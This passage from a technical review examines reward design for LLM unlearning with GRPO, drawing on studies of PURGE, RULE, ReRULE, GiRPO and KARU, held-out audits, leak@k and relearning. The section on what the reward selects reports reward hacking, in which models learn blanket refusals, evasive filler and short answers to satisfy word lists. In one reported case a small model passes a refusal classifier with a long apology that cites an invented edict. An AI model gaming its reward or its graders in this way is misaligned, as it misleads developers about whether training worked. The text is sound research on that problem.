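Here s is the training step, and T controls how fast the exponent γ rises, which is faster when recent rewards vary a lot. The exponent starts at 1 and approaches 9. For the exponential reward, this would be exactly equivalent to a schedule for τ, because (exp(−m/τ))^γ = exp(−mγ/τ). Raising γ from 1 to 9 would divide τ by nine, so a run could begin at τ = 4.5 and end near 0.5.

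With the schedule, the error on a standard text benchmark fell from 0.0238 to 0.0125, and the score on a harder set of tables rose from 87.2 to 90.6 out of 100. The baseline in both cases was a reward that was never sharpened, so part of the gain may come from the steeper reward itself rather than from the timing of the change.

The benefit may also be specific to document parsing. Late in training, a parsing model produces many nearly correct outputs with slightly different scores, and sharpening separates them. An unlearning model at the same stage produces mostly clean answers and a few with a single leak, and τ has no effect on such groups under ordinary GRPO. A schedule would have to lower τ earlier, while groups still contain a range of leak counts. A natural time would be when most groups have at least one clean answer, because a τ below 0.51 ensures that a group of eight with a clean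 answer never reinforces a leak.

Lowering the weight of the whole reward would not achieve this. Wang gradually reduced the weight of the prediction reward, but the agents still failed because dividing by the standard deviation cancelled the change. Lowering τ changes the spacing between the rewards as well as their size, so the division does not cancel its effect.

Another option is to keep τ fixed and penalise leaking separately. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) describes agents that operate iPhone apps. The agents' first reward gave 1 point for each step that a judge approved, up to 30 steps, and 10 for completing the task, so an agent could earn more by taking many approved steps than by finishing quickly. The developers replaced it with one that was negative for wrong actions and unsuccessful endings.

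The exponential reward never ranks a leaking answer above a clean one, but subtracting 1 from the reward of every answer with a violation could widen the gap between them. In an all-fail group, all eight rewards would fall by the same amount and the advantages wouldn't change, so a mild τ could still spread the signal across the group. In the mixed group at τ = 5, the advantage of each one-leak answer would fall from +0.22 to −0.19, while the clean answer's would rise from +1.18 to +2.45. These figures are only arithmetic on one group, and the penalty would have to be tested in a training run to see whether it improves forgetting.

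## When the starting model never produces a compliant answer

Training with the binary reward made steady progress on Phi-3 Mini, the model used in both PURGE papers, so some of that model's answers must have been clean early on. Other models may give almost no clean answers. Balbastre and colleagues encountered this problem with the Qwen2.5 models. A graded reward also failed on these models, and at two model sizes it failed more often than the binary reward.

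### The experiment

They trained the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each run removed one of ten people from RWKU, among them Karl Marx, Bruce Lee, Serena Williams and Jennifer Lopez. Half of the runs had a cold start, which means that reinforcement learning began from the original model. The other half had a warm start, from a model first fine-tuned on examples of the wanted behaviour. For every combination of size, person and start, the researchers tried four rewards:

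| Reward | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Binary | Containing none of the forbidden phrases, which come from PURGE's published lists |
| Anti-refusal | Containing none of those phrases and also not resembling a refusal |
| Rubric | Discussing a broader topic usefully without leaking, as graded by a language model |
| Refusal | Resembling a refusal, according to a classifier |

That makes 320 runs, with one random seed each. For each question, GRPO sampled eight answers of at most 256 tokens, and it trained LoRA weights for at most 150 steps. A run ended early if, on average, 5% or fewer of its groups were active during the first epoch (one pass through the training questions). Balbastre and colleagues count every run that did not end early as learned, even if the model forgot nothing.

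### Which cold starts learned

The table gives the number of people, out of ten, for whom a cold-start run learned. A zero means the published results contain no such run for that combination.

| Model size | Binary | Anti-refusal | Rubric | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 1.5B | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 3B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the two smaller sizes, the rubric did clearly worse than the binary reward. At 3B, the only run that learned used the rubric, but the resulting model still revealed information about its target in 98% of its answers to held-out questions, so the run is very weak evidence for the rubric.

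The larger models failed under every reward. According to Balbastre and colleagues, they appear to concentrate their probability on answers about the target. The smaller models presumably wander off the subject, refuse or ramble often enough to give GRPO different answers to compare. The original models' most likely answers don't reveal this difference, since their median leak rate is 100% at all four sizes, but GRPO also samples less likely answers.

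In pilot runs with the binary reward, the 3B and 7B models still failed to learn when the researchers raised the group size from 8 to 16 and then 32. If every question had the same pass probability p, then at p = 0.64%, 5% of groups of 8 and 19% of groups of 32 would be active. For at most 5% of groups of 32 to be active, p would have to be below about 0.16%, or one clean answer in 600.

The clean answers could also have come from just a few questions. If a model passes half the time on 4% of the questions and never on the rest, only about 4% of the groups are active, whether each group contains 8 answers or 32.

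### Why the rubric did worse than the word list

The rubric has six possible grades, so one might expect it to give a signal more often than a pass-or-fail rule. The classifier first filters out refusals. GPT-5.4-nano then judges each remaining answer on several yes-or-no criteria, and a program assigns the grade for the first row that applies:

| Answer | Grade |
|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 |
| Leaks information specific to the target | 0 |
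| Doesn't leak but still centres on the target | 0.1 |
| Evasive filler | 0.2 if it contains something useful, otherwise 0 |
| Contains no useful information | 0.4 |
| Useful, but not related to the question's broader topic | 0.6 |
| Useful and on the broader topic | 1 |

The judge's instructions define a leak as anything that helps answer the question about the target, even without the target's name, and tell it to assume a leak when in doubt. An answer that reveals one fact about Karl Marx gets 0, the same score as an answer that reveals ten. Only answers that don't leak can score above 0, and the larger models almost never gave such answers.

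The rubric also gives 0 to refusals, which the binary reward accepts if they contain no forbidden phrase. Suppose 99% of a model's answers leak, 0.9% are refusals and 0.1% usefully discuss a broader topic. Under the binary reward, p is 1% and about 8% of groups of eight are active, so the run continues. Under the rubric, only the 0.1% that discuss a broader topic score above 0, so fewer than 1% of groups are active and the run stops after the first epoch.

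Despite its name, the anti-refusal reward doesn't have this weakness. Its lexical part still gives 0.4 to a refusal without forbidden phrases, while a leak earns 0. This probably explains why it matched the binary reward at the smaller sizes.

The refusal reward is also finely graded, because it is the classifier's probability rounded to two decimals. But if a model answers every question directly, all eight probabilities may round to 0.00. The 3B and 7B models did not learn from this reward either.

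A graded reward therefore helps an inactive group only if it varies among the answers that the model already gives. The exponential reward could vary here, because two long answers about Marx will often contain different numbers of forbidden phrases. Balbastre and colleagues define their binary reward using the match count m, but the reward depends only on whether m is zero.

No run in the study used the exponential reward, so it is unknown whether it would have helped the larger models. With the researchers' constant of 10⁻⁴, the reward would need a milder penalty than τ = 0.5 for questions where every answer contains five or more forbidden phrases. The 5% test would also become much less informative, because a run could easily pass it when some bad answers scored higher than others, even if it never produced a clean one.

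### Why PURGE learned from a cold start

Phi-3 Mini has 3.8 billion parameters, which puts it between the two Qwen models that failed. PURGE nevertheless trained it from a cold start with a binary reward. The training questions probably don't account for this, because both groups of researchers took questions from the set that RWKU provides for refusal tuning. Several other things differed:

| | PURGE follow-up | Qwen2.5 study |
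|---|---|---|
| Model | Phi-3 Mini, 3.8B | Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B |
| Length of training | At most 1,500 steps | At most 150 steps |
| KL weight β | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| Forget lists | Built from Phi-3 Mini's own answers | The same lists, reused for Qwen |
| Stop after the first epoch | None mentioned | If 5% or fewer of the groups are active |

The phrase lists are an unlikely cause. Their phrases come from Phi-3 Mini's answers, so they should match fewer of Qwen's answers and make it easier for Qwen to pass.

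The warm starts help to rule out two more of the differences, the heavier KL penalty and the shorter run. With the same KL weight and the same 150 steps, warm-started 3B models trained with the binary reward lowered their RWKU forget score by a median of 0.316, so these differences may slow learning but evidently don't prevent it.

The remaining possible explanations are the model and the early stop. Phi-3 Mini may give a wider range of answers. Before unlearning, it scored only a little over 0.5 on direct questions about the targets, and a wrong answer often contains none of the words on a word list.

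The early stop could matter because each clean answer that GRPO reinforces makes the next one more likely. The 60 held-out questions per person are 20% of the total, so roughly 200 remained for training. A run with ten active groups in the first epoch would therefore have been stopped. Some of the stopped runs might have begun to improve quickly if they had continued for as long as PURGE's. The published training curves average over the ten people, so it is hard to tell which runs had a few active groups and which had none.

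Running the 3B model for 1,500 steps without the early stop would help settle the question. So would sampling a few hundred answers per question from each original model, which would measure p directly without any training.

### Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

The most common remedy is to teach the model some compliant answers first. Balbastre and colleagues generated answers to about a tenth of the questions about each person, with each answer moving to a neighbouring topic. For a question about Bruce Lee's fighting style, the answer might describe martial arts in general. The instructions ruled out refusals, the person's name and anything distinctive about that person.

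Fine-tuning ended once more than 10% of the model's sampled answers earned the rubric's top grade. This threshold is low, but at that rate 57% of groups of eight are active. All 160 warm starts avoided the early stop, compared with 68 of the 160 cold starts.

The fine-tuned models still leaked heavily. When they gave their most likely answer, the median leak rate was 55% for the 0.5B model, 80% for the 1.5B, 89% for the 3B and 97.5% for the 7B. The 7B model had barely changed by this measure, yet all of its later runs had enough active groups to continue. Reinforcement learning needs compliant answers to appear only occasionally in the samples, even if they are much less likely than the model's top answer.

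The next table shows how far the median RWKU forget score fell below the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| Fine-tuning, then binary reward | 0.316 | 0.164 |
| Fine-tuning, then anti-refusal reward | 0.217 | 0.194 |
| Fine-tuning, then rubric | 0.218 | 0.136 |
| Fine-tuning, then refusal reward | 0.261 | 0.036 |

In most cases, reinforcement learning changed the score far more than the fine-tuning that made it possible. The exception is the refusal reward at 7B, where reinforcement learning hardly changed the score after fine-tuning, even though all ten runs count as learned.

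A warm start loses part of reinforcement learning's appeal, because someone again has to write example answers, if only for a small share of the questions. The examples also influence the result. Balbastre and colleagues fine-tuned on exactly the behaviour that the rubric rewards, and they acknowledge that the rubric's good results after a warm start don't prove it superior from a neutral starting point.

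RULE (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method, uses refusals as its examples. The paper explains that pretrained models rarely refuse by default, so at the start every sampled answer gets a poor reward and training becomes unstable. RULE therefore first fine-tunes the model on refusals to a small set of questions about the target. The model then tends to refuse too much, so the reinforcement stage mixes questions about the target with near copies about someone else. For example, a question about Stephen King becomes one about J.K. Rowling, which the model should answer normally.

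On questions about the target, RULE's reward gives half a point for refusing and half for naming the person, to encourage refusals that specify what the model won't discuss. This graded reward would also do little if the starting model never refuses. If all eight answers reveal a fact about King and mention his name, they all score 0.5 and the group is inactive. If only some mention his name, the group is active, but the update teaches the model to say "Stephen King" more often.

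*Replay What Matters* reports RULE's results stage by stage for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The average forget score on RWKU fell from 76.9 out of 100 to 57.1 after fine-tuning and 27.7 after reinforcement learning. The score for neighbouring knowledge fell from 87.6 to 77.4 and then 73.7. Fine-tuning accounts for about 73% of the damage to neighbouring knowledge and 40% of the forgetting. The comparison doesn't include reinforcement learning from the original Llama 3, so it doesn't show how much the final result depended on fine-tuning first.

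The gain from the second stage varies a lot between models. In tests by Xu and colleagues, refusal tuning alone gave Llama 3 a forget score of 58.7, and RULE with GRPO lowered it to 32.5. For the 7B Qwen2.5 model, the score only fell from 47.1 to 43.5. The refusal reward also achieved little with this model in the study by Balbastre and colleagues. These results suggest that training this model to refuse may be a poor way to make it unlearn, even with a warm start, but two results are too few to establish a pattern.

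Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, removed well-known algorithms from language models, one at a time, to see whether the models could reinvent them. A second model judged each answer, giving a reward of 1 if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. In early attempts, almost all the initial answers received 0, so the model had little reward signal to learn from.

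They then added fine-tuning on refusals written in the model's own style. (They call this stage a "cold start", the opposite of how Balbastre and colleagues use the term.) With this stage, the models revealed nothing about the algorithm on 90% to 96% of test questions, depending on the model, up from 0%. These figures are averages over 20 algorithms. Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm was the hardest to remove, at 72% to 82%.

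The three models had between 4 and 12 billion parameters and came from the newer Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families, so the problem isn't limited to Qwen2.5. But Zhao and colleagues mention the failed attempts only briefly, and the high forgetting rates reflect both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### Making more of rare clean answers

If a model occasionally gives a clean answer, a developer can use DAPO's resampling to look for more. At the 5% limit in the Qwen2.5 study, a developer would have to sample 20 groups on average, or 160 answers, to find an active one.

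The extra sampling might have been feasible. The 320 runs took about 89 GPU-hours, an average of 17 minutes each, including runs that ended early. Even with twenty times as much sampling, an average run would take less than six hours. But if only one group in 1,000 were active, finding each active group would take 8,000 answers, and if the model never gave a clean answer, the search would never end.

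Another option is to reuse answers. ReRULE, the method in *Replay What Matters*, adds a memory to RULE's reinforcement stage. Early in training, it stores groups of answers whose average reward is below a threshold, usually 0.4. Later, each step includes a normal GRPO update and an extra one on stored groups. Because an older version of the model wrote the stored answers, ReRULE weights each one, within limits, by how much more or less likely the current model is to produce it than the older version was.

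According to the paper, only cases with a reward of 0 enter the memory at a threshold of 0.4. If "cases" meant groups in which every answer scored 0, replaying them would achieve nothing because their advantages are all zero. The useful groups must be those with mostly poor answers and a few good ones. For example, a group with one answer worth 1 and seven worth 0 has an average of 0.125, and replaying it reinforces the good answer again, but replay can't create the first good answer.

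ReRULE's clearest gain was in preserving knowledge. On MUSE-Books, a benchmark for removing the Harry Potter books from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, RULE had already reduced the two forget scores to 0.0 and 1.4. ReRULE kept those scores the same and raised the utility score from 46.3 to 56.2, slightly above the original model's 55.2. When the memory stored groups at random instead, utility stayed at 46.3. Training took only 5–11% longer than with RULE on the paper's three benchmarks.

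On RWKU, ReRULE lowered the forget score from RULE's 27.7 to 24.2 and hardly changed the score for neighbouring knowledge. The 3.5-point improvement needs some caution because two runs of RULE can differ by more than that. Xu and colleagues measured 32.5 for RULE with the same type of model on the same benchmark. ReRULE's refusals were also less helpful, and their score fell from 71.9 to 56.3.

All of these tests began after RULE's refusal tuning. Nobody appears to have published results on replay or resampling for unlearning from a cold start.

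### Learning from the unwanted answers

Resampling and replay both depend on finding a good answer. A training method could also use the bad answers directly.

Shi and Wang (2026), in *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents*, do this for sequences of actions. They want an agent to stop completing a task in one particular way, perhaps because an attacker planted a harmful step in it, but still be able to complete the task in other ways. Their method, GiRPO, inserts the unwanted sequence into a normal GRPO group as if the agent had just produced it. The inserted sequence always gets a reward slightly below the lowest in the group.

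Simply adding the inserted sequence to the group would distort the other advantages. In an example by Shi and Wang, four attempts each earn 10 and the inserted sequence gets 9.9. Standard GRPO would assign +0.5 to each attempt and −2 to the inserted sequence, which reinforces the attempts only because they differ from the inserted sequence. GiRPO computes the mean and standard deviation from the real attempts alone, so their advantages remain 0, as in any inactive group. Because the standard deviation is 0, the inserted sequence would get an enormous negative advantage, so GiRPO limits it to −0.1 in this example.

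The same calculation yields an update even when every real attempt in a group earns 0. In ALFWorld, the simulated household, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen agent originally repeated the unwanted sequence exactly in 33.9% of attempts at one type of cleaning task. GiRPO reduced this to 1.4%, while the success rate on those tasks fell only from 91.5% to 88.4%. Continued training with ordinary GRPO left exact repetition at 23.4%. In a simulated online shop, GiRPO reduced exact repetition from 19.4% to 3.9%.

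Knowledge would be harder to remove this way. An agent can often clean an object and put it away through a different sequence of actions, but almost any truthful answer about King's first novel reveals *Carrie*. Making one wording less likely could shift probability to another that also reveals the title. In the household tests, a judge model's rating of the similarity between the agent's actions and the unwanted sequence fell only from 83.0% to 60.5%. That may be enough if the agent has dropped the harmful step, but an answer similar to a forbidden one usually still leaks the information. A developer would probably have to insert many different leaking answers, which would bring back some of the risks of gradient ascent.

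The token rewards from Xu and colleagues avoid the problem of wording because they penalise "Carrie" itself. KARU, the full method, adds two more components. The first spreads the model's prediction at a word like "Carrie" over many alternatives, which makes the probability less likely to move to *The Shining*. With GRPO on Llama 3, adding this component to the token rewards lowered the forget score from 25.6 to 22.1, but it also lowered the score for neighbouring knowledge from 70.4 to 65.3. The second component trains more often on the retained questions that most resemble the forgotten ones. Adding it raised the neighbouring knowledge score to 71.1, with a forget score of 22.6. On the 7B Qwen2.5 model, where RULE had gained so little from reinforcement learning, KARU lowered the forget score from 43.5 to 29.0.

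Neither the token penalty nor the spreading of predictions requires a compliant answer, so in principle both could work with a model that never gives one. But such a model would almost never earn the +1 reward for words of refusal. Nearly all of its signal on these questions would be penalties for naming facts, and it would have to work out for itself what to say instead. Xu and colleagues avoided this by starting from RULE's refusal-tuned model, and they leave a version without the separate first stage to future work.

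## What behaviour the reward selects

A rule that only penalises forbidden facts doesn't specify what the model should say instead. The binary, exponential and PageRank rewards all give 1 to "I can't help with that", a wrong answer, an empty answer and a useful paragraph about horror fiction in general. The reward curve can therefore rise quickly while the model learns something its developers didn't want. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

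### Ways to satisfy a word list

Refusing is the simplest way to avoid every name on a list. Paraphrases and aliases also pass under both the graded and binary rewards. "The author of the novel about a telekinetic girl at a school prom" identifies King without using his name or the title *Carrie*, and an exact search misses a misspelt title. Zaradoukas and colleagues suggest adding a measure of similarity in meaning to catch paraphrases.

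The starting model largely determines which of these behaviours becomes most common. In the KL theory described earlier, answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions relative to each other, and all clean answers have the same reward. If a model originally refuses 0.9% of the time, gives useful general answers 0.1% of the time and otherwise leaks, the optimal model refuses about 90% of the time.

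Actual training may favour refusals even more, because they nearly always pass, whereas a long answer about martial arts may accidentally contain a phrase from Bruce Lee's list. The opening words of a refusal would then earn a positive advantage more reliably than those of a general answer.

### Why a raw count favours short answers

Longer answers have more chances to mention a forbidden item. Suppose such items occur at random, once per 50 words on average. A 10-word answer is clean 82% of the time, and a 100-word answer only 14% of the time. The average exponential reward at τ = 0.5 is 0.84 for the short answer and 0.18 for the long one, so the sparse and exponential rewards favour short answers about equally on average.

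When every answer in a group leaks, the binary reward gives no signal, but the exponential reward still favours the answer with the fewest matches, which will often be the shortest. A 20-word answer with two forbidden items scores higher than a 300-word essay with eight, although forbidden items are nearly four times as dense in the shorter answer. Dividing the count by the answer's length would instead let the model raise its reward by padding its answers. The PageRank reward ignores repetitions, which should weaken the pressure towards short answers, but a longer answer still tends to name more different items.

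PURGE's objective also averages over the tokens of each answer. If a 10-token refusal and a 100-token answer have equal advantages, each token of the refusal gets ten times as much weight. Averaging also reduces the per-token penalty on long leaking answers, so its overall effect on answer length is unclear.

Balbastre and colleagues observed shorter answers during training with the binary and refusal rewards. Under the anti-refusal reward, answers became temporarily shorter in several groups of runs. The models first learned to avoid forbidden words by writing little, then wrote more as the penalty on refusals took effect. The argument about counts and brevity under the exponential reward remains an inference, because the study didn't include that reward.

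### The held-out audit

To find out what the trained models actually did, Balbastre and colleagues set aside 60 questions per person that played no part in training. Each model gave its single most likely answer to each question. A judge model, GPT-5.6-luna, then decided whether each of six labels applied:

- Lexical leakage: the answer mentions the target, including by an alias or a misspelling.
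- Semantic leakage: it reveals information specific to the target.
- Prompt helpfulness: it usefully answers the question as asked.
- Broad-topic helpfulness: it gives useful information about the wider subject.
- Refusal: it refuses, claims not to know, avoids the topic or switches to generic talk about AI policy.
- Language drift: it slips into another language.

The table shows results for the warm starts. Each figure is the median over ten people.

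| Model | Reward | Refuses or avoids | Leaks information | Useful on the broader topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Binary | 98% | 3% | 6% |
| 1.5B | Binary | 99% | 1% | 2% |
| 3B | Binary | 73% | 33% | 60% |
| 7B | Binary | 18% | 50% | 96% |
| 0.5B | Rubric | 71% | 1% | 98% |
| 1.5B | Rubric | 61% | 3% | 99% |
| 3B | Rubric | 83% | 2% | 98% |
| 7B | Rubric | 78% | 2% | 98% |

Trained with the same binary reward, the small models avoid nearly everything, while the 7B model leaks half the time. This roughly follows their behaviour after fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning, when 40%, 10%, 8% and 0% of answers were labelled refusals, from the smallest model to the largest. The 1.5B model's refusal rate rose from 10% to 99%, much further than the KL theory would suggest, which fits with refusals being a more reliable way to pass.

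The rubric's high refusal figures can include useful answers, because the labels overlap and "refusal" includes avoiding the topic. If a user asks which fighting style Bruce Lee created and the model describes martial arts in general, the answer avoids the question but gives useful information. At 0.5B, 98% of the rubric model's answers were useful on the broader topic and 71% counted as refusal or avoidance, so most must have been both. The binary model of the same size gave useful answers only 6% of the time, so its avoidance was mostly unhelpful.

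Broad helpfulness alone is not evidence of unlearning either, because the original models scored 96% to 97% on it while leaking in nearly every answer. The rubric stood out by combining high helpfulness with little leakage at all four model sizes.

The 50% leakage at 7B could reflect evasion of the word list or unfinished training. Leakage was 97.5% before reinforcement learning, and 150 steps may have been too few to reduce it further. Balbastre and colleagues don't report how many of the leaking answers contained a listed phrase, so either explanation fits these figures. The 7B model named its target in only 35% of answers, so some answers leaked without the name. This hints at evasion, but those answers could still contain other listed phrases.

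Results also varied widely between people. Leakage for the binary 7B models had an interquartile range of 14% to 62%, and each person had only one training run per condition. The audit also suits the rubric, because broad-topic helpfulness closely resembles the behaviour that earns the rubric's top grade. The audit and training used different judges, so the model that assigned the rewards did not also assess the results, but both judges are OpenAI models and may share blind spots. The paper reports no comparison with human ratings.

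### How a model gamed the refusal classifier

The anti-refusal reward is meant to close a loophole by giving extra credit to clean answers that a classifier doesn't recognise as refusals. A 1.5B model trained with it from a cold start still avoided the question when asked how the Industrial Revolution influenced Karl Marx. It apologised, cited an "Edict on Maintaining Internet Information Security", explained at length that political figures could be controversial, and offered to help with something else.

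The answer contains nothing about Marx's ideas, yet it passed the classifier. The reward was designed to discourage refusals but selected longer ones, and the audit labelled a median of 100% of the answers from these cold-started 1.5B models as refusal or avoidance.

After a warm start, the same reward produced useful general answers, but leakage ranged from 31% to 58% across the four sizes. Checking for refusal and listed words evidently wasn't enough to keep the information out.

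### What an RWKU score leaves out

Refusals, wrong answers and general answers all score low on RWKU's forget probes, so models with similar scores can behave very differently. The next table compares the benchmark with the audit for the warm-started 3B models.

| Reward | Fall in RWKU forget score | Leaks information | Useful on the broader topic | Refuses or avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.316 | 33% | 60% | 73% |
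| Anti-refusal | 0.217 | 45% | 95% | 33% |
| Rubric | 0.218 | 2% | 98% | 83% |
| Refusal | 0.261 | 0% | 7% | 100% |

All four rewards appear to work. The binary reward lowers the forget score the most, although a third of the answers from the model trained with it leak. The anti-refusal reward and the rubric score almost the same on RWKU, but their leak rates are 45% and 2%, respectively.

On RWKU's utility tests, the refusal reward lowered fluency to 6.2, compared with 6.9 to 7.2 for the other three rewards. The fluency score measures the variety of word sequences in answers to general instructions, so very short or repetitive text scores low. But factual recall was highest for the refusal reward, at 0.238, and lowest for the rubric, at 0.128, probably because the recall test uses an F1 score, which penalises extra words, and the rubric trains models to write at length. Someone who looked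 only at forgetting and factual recall could easily prefer the model that refuses everything.

The benchmark can also show less change than the audit. With the refusal reward and a warm start, the 1.5B models refused or avoided every audit question in the median case, but their RWKU forget score fell by only 0.024. Balbastre and colleagues take such cases as a sign that the benchmark misses changes in behaviour. Another possible explanation is that the audit questions come from the same pool as the training questions, while RWKU also uses fill-in-the-blank and adversarial questions. A model may have learned to refuse one style of question and still complete a sentence about the same fact, as Jin and colleagues found with refusal tuning. If so, the small drop in the RWKU score would reflect a real weakness that the audit did not detect.

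In their July comparison of graded rewards, Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues report RWKU scores for the exponential and PageRank rewards but no sample answers or behavioural labels, and nobody else appears to have audited either reward. The threefold speed-up therefore refers only to how quickly a model reached a given score. PageRank-softmax may have removed knowledge faster, or it may have led the model to give short, evasive or wrong answers sooner. The forget score would fall in any of these cases.

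Results from Qwen2.5 may not carry over to Phi-3 Mini. The sample answers in the original PURGE paper were mostly confident errors rather than refusals. The July paper's fluency scores total about 132 for 20 people, or 6.6 each, and hardly differ between rewards, compared with 4.8 for cold-started 0.5B Qwen models trained with the binary reward. So Phi-3 Mini probably didn't start giving refusals or fragments to everyone, but fluency on general instructions doesn't show how it answers questions about King.

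Auditing the models saved at steps 100, 500 and 1,500 would settle much of this. With 60 questions for each of 20 people, comparing two rewards at those three steps would mean judging 7,200 answers, which is little work compared with the training.

### The case for keeping the word list

A text search takes very little computation, gives the same result every time and has no judge that the model could mislead. Zaradoukas and colleagues report that PURGE leaked less than the original model under eight of RWKU's nine kinds of adversarial question, and argue that penalising whole answers suppresses the surrounding context as well as the listed words. The lower leakage is evidence against the narrowest kind of word avoidance, although refusals or wrong answers would also reduce measured leakage.

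Training with a judge model takes more computing time and money. In the study by Balbastre and colleagues, the rubric runs took about 32 GPU-hours, compared with 21 for the binary reward and 14 for the refusal reward, even though fewer of the rubric runs got past the first epoch. Longer answers explain part of the difference. These figures don't include the price of sending thousands of answers to a commercial model. The provider may also change or withdraw that model.

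The rubric's judge also made mistakes. It gave full marks to a 7B model's answer about Bruce Lee that rambled about martial arts and action films, included doubtful details and broke off mid-sentence at the length limit. The answer avoided the target, as intended, but few readers would call it good. A model trained for longer against this judge might learn to produce fluent filler with invented facts, since none of the judge's criteria covers factual accuracy.

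Refusal is also sometimes the right outcome. If the target is a private person's home address, there is no useful general answer, and a model that always declines is behaving correctly. A word list may then be an adequate reward, if it covers every way of writing the address. Where developers want helpful answers as well, they could train with the word list and use a judge only to audit the result. The audit would show whether the model had learned to refuse everything, but wouldn't prevent it.

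### Leakage under repeated sampling

The audit covered only each model's most likely answer. Users of a deployed system usually get sampled answers, and they can ask again. If each sampled answer has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak in 128 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or 72%. Such rare leaks matter for the binary reward because its signal fades once nearly all answers pass.

*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measures the problem directly by scoring each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it reveals. It defines leak@k as the expected score of the most revealing of k samples. The table gives the paper's results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. For these results, a language model judges whether each answer implies the correct one.

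| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| Retrained without the forgotten data | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| Their own method | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

NPO's score more than triples between one sample and 128, reaching 0.745. But the retrained model's score rises almost as steeply. That model never saw the forgotten authors, so it must be guessing, which is often possible when the answer is a genre or a parent's occupation. The gap between the two models is the fair measure of remaining knowledge, and it grows from 0.037 to 0.123. Repeated sampling therefore reveals knowledge that NPO left behind, but much less than one would infer from NPO's score alone.

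Leakage depends heavily on the sampling settings. When Reisizadeh and colleagues restricted sampling to the most probable words, leakage on TOFU stayed nearly flat even after many attempts. It rose when they allowed the full range of words, because the model could then pick an unlikely first piece of the secret and produce the rest with high confidence. A company that runs its own model can restrict sampling, but it can't control how others sample from a copy they have downloaded.

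None of the models in these tests were produced by reinforcement learning, which might do better. GRPO samples answers during training and penalises those that leak, including some that the model would rarely give. The researchers' own method is similar. It repeatedly samples answers, adds the leaking ones to the material to be forgotten, and trains again. They call it RULE, but it is unrelated to the refusal method of the same name. Its low score suggests that training on a model's own leaks helps. However, with eight answers per question, GRPO will seldom sample a leak that occurs once in 1,000 attempts.

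### Relearning

Further training can also bring knowledge back, even when the new data doesn't contain it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless sets of questions. One set covered other facts about the forgotten authors, such as their birthplaces. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the questions the model should no longer answer.

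Training on similarly worded questions restored the forgotten names more effectively than training on questions with the same subject. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about the same authors restored none of the names, while name questions about strangers restored them within a few updates. Yoon and colleagues saw the same pattern with NPO and with a third method, SCRUB, where recovery was complete. The unlearning seems to have suppressed a way of answering more than the facts themselves. If so, a model that has learned to refuse questions about King might stop refusing when a customer fine-tunes it on ordinary questions and answers about other writers.

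Rewording the forget questions in many ways before unlearning made the models more resistant. A developer using GRPO could vary the training questions in the same way without changing the reward.

Studies disagree on whether text must be related to the forgotten material to restore a model's knowledge of it. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that a few related samples restored the knowledge fully, while unrelated samples did not. Yoon and colleagues found that even *lorem ipsum* filler text revived knowledge of Harry Potter about as well as text on the subject. The two papers used different unlearning methods, and "unrelated" text can still resemble the forgotten material in form.

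Good scores before an attack are little evidence that unlearning will withstand it. A judge model rated the method in *BLADE* (2026) as leaking almost nothing on TOFU, but the method's performance still suffered after one pass of fine-tuning on the forgotten data. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), two versions of RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal representations of a topic, regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Some other models regained little, but only because unlearning had already ruined their general behaviour.

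None of these relearning results come from reinforcement learning with a forget list. Balbastre and colleagues say that their measurements don't rule out relearning or extraction. Zaradoukas and colleagues have released their PURGE-trained models, so outside researchers could test them with repeated sampling and harmless fine-tuning.
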